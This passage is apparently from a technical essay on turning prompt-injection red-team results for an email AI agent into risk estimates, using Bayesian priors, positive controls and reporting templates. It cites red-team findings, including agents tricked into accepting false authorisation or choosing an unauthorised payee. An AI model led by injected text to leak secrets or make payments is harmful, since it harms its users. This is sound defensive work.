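| Professional group | Hundreds of hours or more | Specialists with automated search | Tens of thousands of dollars or more | Institute experts, Google DeepMind's swarms |

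For each class of attacker, the owner needs to guess how many campaigns there will be per year and how likely one is to succeed. The red team's result is mostly evidence about the classes that resemble the red team. If two skilled people spend a hundred hours without breaking the agent, the owner should lower the estimated chance of success a great deal for amateurs and only a little for a professional group.

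#### What incident data can add

Reports of real attacks show which goals and routes attackers choose. For example, Zscaler found hidden web text aimed at cryptocurrency payments, which is a reason to give web pages more weight for any agent that can pay. The agent owner's logs are even better because they record how often attacks arrive and whether the same sender tries again.

An owner can also use logs to put an upper bound on how often serious campaigns happen. If the owner would notice every serious campaign and has seen none in two years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per year. If the owner would notice only half of them, the bound is 3 per year. Both bounds also assume that the agent stays equally attractive to attackers, which would no longer be true if it got access to the company's bank account.

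Incident reports can't supply a success rate because victims may never discover a theft or may keep it secret, and failed campaigns are seldom reported. Until someone builds the public collection of real attacks that Kaur called for, the shares assigned to the classes will rest largely on judgement.

### The worst case or a realistic mix

Security researchers often skip this exercise and ask what the strongest plausible attacker could do, as Nasr and colleagues did with the twelve defences they tested. That way, they don't have to guess who will attack. The approach also accounts for the spread of expertise, since a novice may need only five minutes to copy a method that took an expert 30 hours to find.

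A worst-case analysis that asks only whether a break is possible gives nearly the same answer for every system. The Institute broke every system it tested, so such an analysis would treat a model that took 10 minutes to break the same as one that took 7 hours. An owner choosing between those two models, or deciding what monitoring is worth, needs to know how many attackers would give up between 10 minutes and 7 hours.

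People who favour testing against a realistic mix of attackers also argue that tests give attackers advantages they would lack in practice. Anthropic notes that its public challenge graded answers automatically, while a real criminal would have to try out dangerous instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate persistent users and update the defence. The operator of any monitored agent could respond in the same way. Automatic grading is less of an advantage against agents than against chat models, because an attacker who steals a password can immediately check whether it works.

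The mix has its own weakness, because the rarest class of attacker can account for most of the risk. Suppose 99% of campaigns are casual and succeed one time in 10,000, and 1% are professional and succeed 30% of the time. The average chance that a campaign succeeds is then 0.31%, and professionals account for about 97% of it. If they run 2% of campaigns instead, the risk nearly doubles, and no red-team result can show which share is right.

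Assuming the worst case is better for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do, particularly where one mistake is irreversible, because a low average risk does not limit the damage from a single successful attack. Assuming a realistic mix of attackers is better for comparing two versions of an agent, setting a security budget or estimating a yearly probability of compromise. An owner who uses the mix should publish the share assigned to professional attackers and show how the result changes when that share is several times larger.

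## A worked estimate, and what to report

The probability that an attack campaign succeeds depends on how much effort the attackers spend and how long the agent's weakest point takes to find. A red team's null result is evidence about the second factor. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to combine the two.

Suppose the red team behind the 400-attempt log worked for 200 hours and spent 30% of that time on valid attempts, which gives 60 effective hours without a success. Before the test, the owner thought a skilled attacker might need 10, 200 or 5,000 hours on average to find the weakest point, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In each case the owner assumes an exponential waiting time, so the chance of finding nothing in *t* hours is e^(−*t*/mean).

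### From 60 clean hours to a probability

The owner multiplies each prior probability by the chance of 60 clean hours, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

| Average time to find the weakest point | Prior | Chance of 60 clean hours | Prior × chance | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.3 | e^(−6) = 0.0025 | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
| 200 hours | 0.4 | e^(−0.3) = 0.741 | 0.2963 | 0.499 |
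| 5,000 hours | 0.3 | e^(−0.012) = 0.988 | 0.2964 | 0.499 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.5935 | 1 |

The 0.5935 is the probability the owner should have given to a null result before the test began. An attacker with *h* hours succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*h*/mean), which the owner averages over the three cases. For a casual attacker with 5 hours, this gives

0.001 × 0.393 + 0.499 × 0.0247 + 0.499 × 0.0010 ≈ 1.3%,

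and for a patient attacker with 1,000 hours,

0.001 × 1 + 0.499 × 0.993 + 0.499 × 0.181 ≈ 59%.

With the prior probabilities, the same calculation gives 12.8% for the casual attacker and 75% for the patient one. The test has therefore cut the first estimate almost tenfold and the second by about a fifth.

Sixty hours of testing without a compromise is about 300 times less likely if the weakness takes 10 hours to find than if it takes 200. Casual attackers are mostly a threat to agents with 10-hour weaknesses, and the test has nearly ruled those out. A patient attacker would almost certainly find a 200-hour weakness too, but the test is only weak evidence against one. A clean result is only a quarter less likely with a 200-hour weakness than with a 5,000-hour one, so the odds move from 4:3 in favor of the 200-hour weakness to even.

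If the owner had treated all 200 hours as valid, the estimates would have been 0.9% for the casual attacker and 46% for the patient attacker. The error is small for the casual attacker, but it understates the patient attacker's chance by 13 percentage points. With 400 effective hours, the patient attacker's chance would be 31%.

All of these are expert hours. If a casual attacker needs five hours to do what an expert does in one, the 1.3% falls to 0.3%.

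### Which inputs move the answer

The next table changes one input at a time. The prior weights are in the order 10, 200 and 5,000 hours.

| Change | Casual attacker, 5 hours | Patient attacker, 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 59% |
| Pessimistic prior (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.9% | 74% |
| Optimistic prior (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.8% | 40% |
| The hardest weakness takes 1,000 hours, not 5,000 | 1.6% | 82% |
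| A 20% prior chance of no findable weakness | 0.9% | 41% |
| A 40% chance that the whole test was ineffective | 7.4% | 67% |
| An even chance that an update reset the evidence | 7.1% | 67% |
| An update that certainly reset the evidence | 12.8% | 75% |

The risk estimate for the casual attacker depends mainly on whether the test worked and still applies. For the patient attacker, the estimate changes most with the difficulty of the hardest weakness, and 60 hours of testing provide almost no information about that.

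#### A team that sometimes misses what is there

The 40% in the table comes from a positive control, a test on copies of the agent with planted weaknesses. If the team breaks only six of ten copies, it may be unable to find some kinds of weakness.

Search planners have a way to allow for this. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, aircraft and ships saw no debris for almost six days. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, thought this so unlikely that they assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. If *q* was the chance that an effective search would miss a wreck at a given spot, they used 0.7 + 0.3*q* instead. For the red team, the chance of 60 clean hours becomes

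0.4 + 0.6e^(−60/mean).

The null result also makes it more likely that the test was ineffective, raising the probability from 40% to 53%.

Ships had also listened for the flight recorders' beacons over the area where the wreck lay, but the beacons had apparently failed. The search that found the wreck took a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that planners who treated the searched area as empty would never have found it.

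A 60% control result could also mean that the team works at 60% efficiency throughout. The 60 hours then count as 36, and the casual attacker's chance is 1.8% instead of 7.4%. Stone and colleagues had a similar problem with the two beacons. The chance of detecting at least one was 92% if they survived or failed independently, but 72% if they always survived or failed together. To choose between the two estimates, the owner can look at the four copies that the team didn't break. If all four needed an attack spread over several days, the team probably lacks that technique, and 7.4% is the better estimate.

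Control results vary widely even on easy targets. Erdem reports that one automated attacker fully broke the deliberately vulnerable server in 85% of runs and another in 25%. If those rates replace the 60% in the formula, the casual attacker's chance is 4% with the first and 11% with the second. Both attackers' rates are for single runs, so a team that runs the attacker repeatedly should do better, unless its runs fail for the same reason.

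#### An agent with no findable weakness

Like a beta prior, the three-case model implies that an attacker with unlimited time always succeeds. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, avoid this by giving some probability, *p*₀, to software having no relevant fault. If faulty software fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of surviving *n* uses is

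*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. In the example, the test raises the probability of "no findable weakness" from 20% to 30%, so even an attacker with unlimited time has at most a 70% chance of success.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini were writing about aircraft software, where strict development standards can justify confidence that the software has no faults. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence that a model resists prompt injection. The 20% is easier to defend if the agent has no tool that could carry out the forbidden action.

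An owner who will state only that 20% can still calculate a worst case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with a few stated beliefs. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, uses this method to derive worst-case predictions of future failure-free operation. The worst case is about 5.6% for the casual attacker, reached if the weakness takes around 36 hours to find, and 75% for the patient one, reached if it takes around 235 hours. Without the 20%, the worst case would be 100% for both, because someone certain that the weakness takes minutes to find could dismiss any failure to find it as luck.

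#### Updates

Giving older attempts half weight is one way to keep part of their evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes another, for a self-driving car that has driven safely through one season and must now drive in another. In the paper's example, if an assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse, a thousand failure-free scenarios from the old season can replace about 120 from the new one. But the paper keeps the car's software fixed and leaves software changes for future work, so an agent's owner can't apply that ratio directly.

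Agents also change repeatedly. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (2026) deals with a similar problem in Nigeria. Each month without a polio case made it more likely that the wild virus had gone, but the calculation also includes a chance of around 1 in 1,000 each month that the virus has returned. If each update to the email agent has a 5% chance of introducing a 10-hour weakness, a single update raises the casual attacker's chance of success from 1.3% to 3.2%, but the patient attacker's only from 59% to 61%. Briefly retesting for easy weaknesses after every update would therefore remove much of the added risk from casual attackers.

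### A year with several attackers

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn red-team hours into a yearly risk from people who misuse an AI assistant. They calculate expected yearly damage as

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts in a year, *D* the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people invest. The email agent's owner can use the same formula with a simpler distribution. With 50 casual campaigns and one patient campaign, the expected number of successes is 50 × 0.0133 + 0.588 ≈ 1.25. At $20,000 each, the expected damage is about $25,000 a year.

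The chance of at least one compromise is harder to calculate because all the attackers face the same weakness. If a patient attacker fails for 1,000 hours, the weakness is probably the 5,000-hour kind, and the next patient attacker's chance of success drops from 59% to 19%. The usual formula for repeated campaigns would leave it at 59%.

The correct method is to calculate the year's risk separately for each kind of weakness and then average the results. With exponential waiting times, the attackers' hours add up, so 50 casual attackers together have the same chance of compromising the agent as one attacker with 250 hours.

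| Campaigns in the year | Treated as independent | Same weakness for all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 casual | 49% | 38% |
| 50 casual and 1 patient | 79% | 61% |
| 5 patient | 99% | 82% |

A shared weakness lowers the chance of at least one compromise but raises the chance of several. In the second row, 1.25 successes are expected per year, but only 61% of possible years have any, so those years average about two. These figures assume that attackers keep their methods to themselves. If the first to succeed publishes the attack, the others may need only minutes to succeed.

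Clymer and colleagues assume in their model that attempts are independent, and they say that some of the model's assumptions "are false". They also simulate the sudden release of a method that defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, so they consider a one-month response fast enough. But they have in mind misuse that takes weeks of work, while someone who copies an attack on an email agent can steal a password the same day.

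An owner who can't accept a 61% risk could start with a shorter period and fewer users. Rushby and colleagues think aircraft certification works roughly this way. Regulators need enough confidence for a small fleet's first six months, which then provide evidence for the next six. If the 1,250 attack hours in the second row were spread evenly over the year, the first month's risk would be 21%. A month with no detected compromise counts as evidence only if the owner would have noticed a successful attack and knows that attackers tried.

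### What to publish

Kaur proposes a 22-entry template for reporting a null result, including the trial unit, the number of trials, the control result, the upper bound and the prior odds. An agent's owner should add entries for invalid attempts, software versions, effective hours and attackers' access, which the template lacks. A shortened version for the example might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
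|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | A stored secret reaches an outside address |
| Trial unit | One attempt; all attempts belong to one campaign |
| Valid attempts | 120, with no successes |
| Invalid attempts | 140 blocked by the team's quota, 35 malformed, 105 made before an update |
| Versions | Model, instructions, email tool and permissions, with the date of each change |
| Effective hours | 60 of 200 |
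| Attackers' access | Email only; testers saw replies but not the agent's reasoning |
| Positive control | The team broke 6 of 10 copies with planted weaknesses |
| 95% upper bound | 2.5% per attempt, if independent; 95% per campaign |
| Priors | Three sets of weights, chosen before the test |
| Estimated chance of compromise | 2.5% to 17% for 5 hours of attack, 45% to 86% for 1,000 hours |

The choice of trial unit matters even when a developer publishes exact counts. Kaur cites a 2023 model card in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a harmful response from Claude 2. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful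 outcomes and trials.

*GreyZone* (2026) recommends judging adaptive attacks by complete episodes instead of single messages. In one of its cases, an agent rejected a request but later accepted the attacker's claim to be authorised. In another, a banking assistant chose an unauthorised payee and asked for confirmation. The testers didn't count that as a successful attack because they required a completed payment. This is reasonable as long as the report states that requirement.

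The owner should list the reasons for invalid attempts separately, because a single total doesn't show which ones a real attacker could avoid. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied failure logs that didn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. They found that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

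"Expert red team" is also too vague a description of the testers' access. OpenAI lists what it gave the UK AI Security Institute's testers, including prototypes of its safeguards, model versions without some of the usual restrictions and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. A null result from testers with that much help would be much stronger evidence of security than one from testers who could only send emails.

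#### Wording the claim

A company might be tempted to summarise the example as follows:

> Our AI agent withstood 200 hours of expert attacks without a single breach, proving that it is secure against prompt injection.

The 200 hours include 140 that tested nothing relevant, and no null result proves security. A better version would be:

> Our red team spent 60 effective hours, out of 200 in total, attacking the current version of our agent by email. None of its 120 valid attempts sent a stored secret to an outside address. The same team broke six of ten copies with planted weaknesses. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar attempts is 2.5%. We estimate that an attacker with 5 hours has a 2.5% to 17% chance of success, and one with 1,000 hours has a 45% to 86% chance, depending on our prior assumptions. We did not test web pages, shared documents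 or later versions.

Results for one attack route can be useless for estimating the risk on another. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. When it operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

### Whether the priors are guesswork

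The final percentages look more scientific than they are, because the owner made up the weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Clymer and colleagues concede that the parameters of their own model are highly uncertain, but they think such a model is usually better than none.

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by asking companies to justify their prior, include evidence that counts against it, and show how the results change under other reasonable priors. The next table shows how the estimate for the email agent changes under different priors, using the 60% control result and the more cautious reading of it.

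| Prior weights | Casual attacker, before and after the test | Patient attacker, before and after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 4.7% → 2.5% | 51% → 45% |
| Middle (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 12.8% → 7.4% | 75% → 67% |
| Pessimistic (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 24% → 17% | 92% → 86% |

The optimist's and the pessimist's estimates of the risk from the patient attacker differ by 41 percentage points both before and after the test. Readers who see all three rows can tell that the test was too short and too unreliable to settle that disagreement. Readers who see only the middle row might think the test had measured a 67% risk.

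A more sensitive test would make the choice of prior less important for casual attackers. If the team had broken every control, the casual attackers' chance after the test would range only from 0.8% to 1.9%, depending on the prior. *Combining information from surveys of several species to estimate the probability of freedom from Echinococcus multilocularis* found a similar pattern in surveys for a tapeworm in Scandinavia. In 2000, when surveillance was weak, a more optimistic prior raised the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite from 53% to 82%. By the end of 2009, after years of better surveillance, the same change made no difference.

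But the 2009 result depended on how rare an infection the surveys were meant to detect. When the researchers assumed that the parasite would infect 0.05% of foxes instead of 1%, the probability that Sweden was free of it fell to 54%. A red team's result depends in the same way on what is assumed about the 5,000-hour weakness. The owner can pay for a longer test to reduce the guesswork, or make the weakness matter less by limiting what a compromised agent can do.
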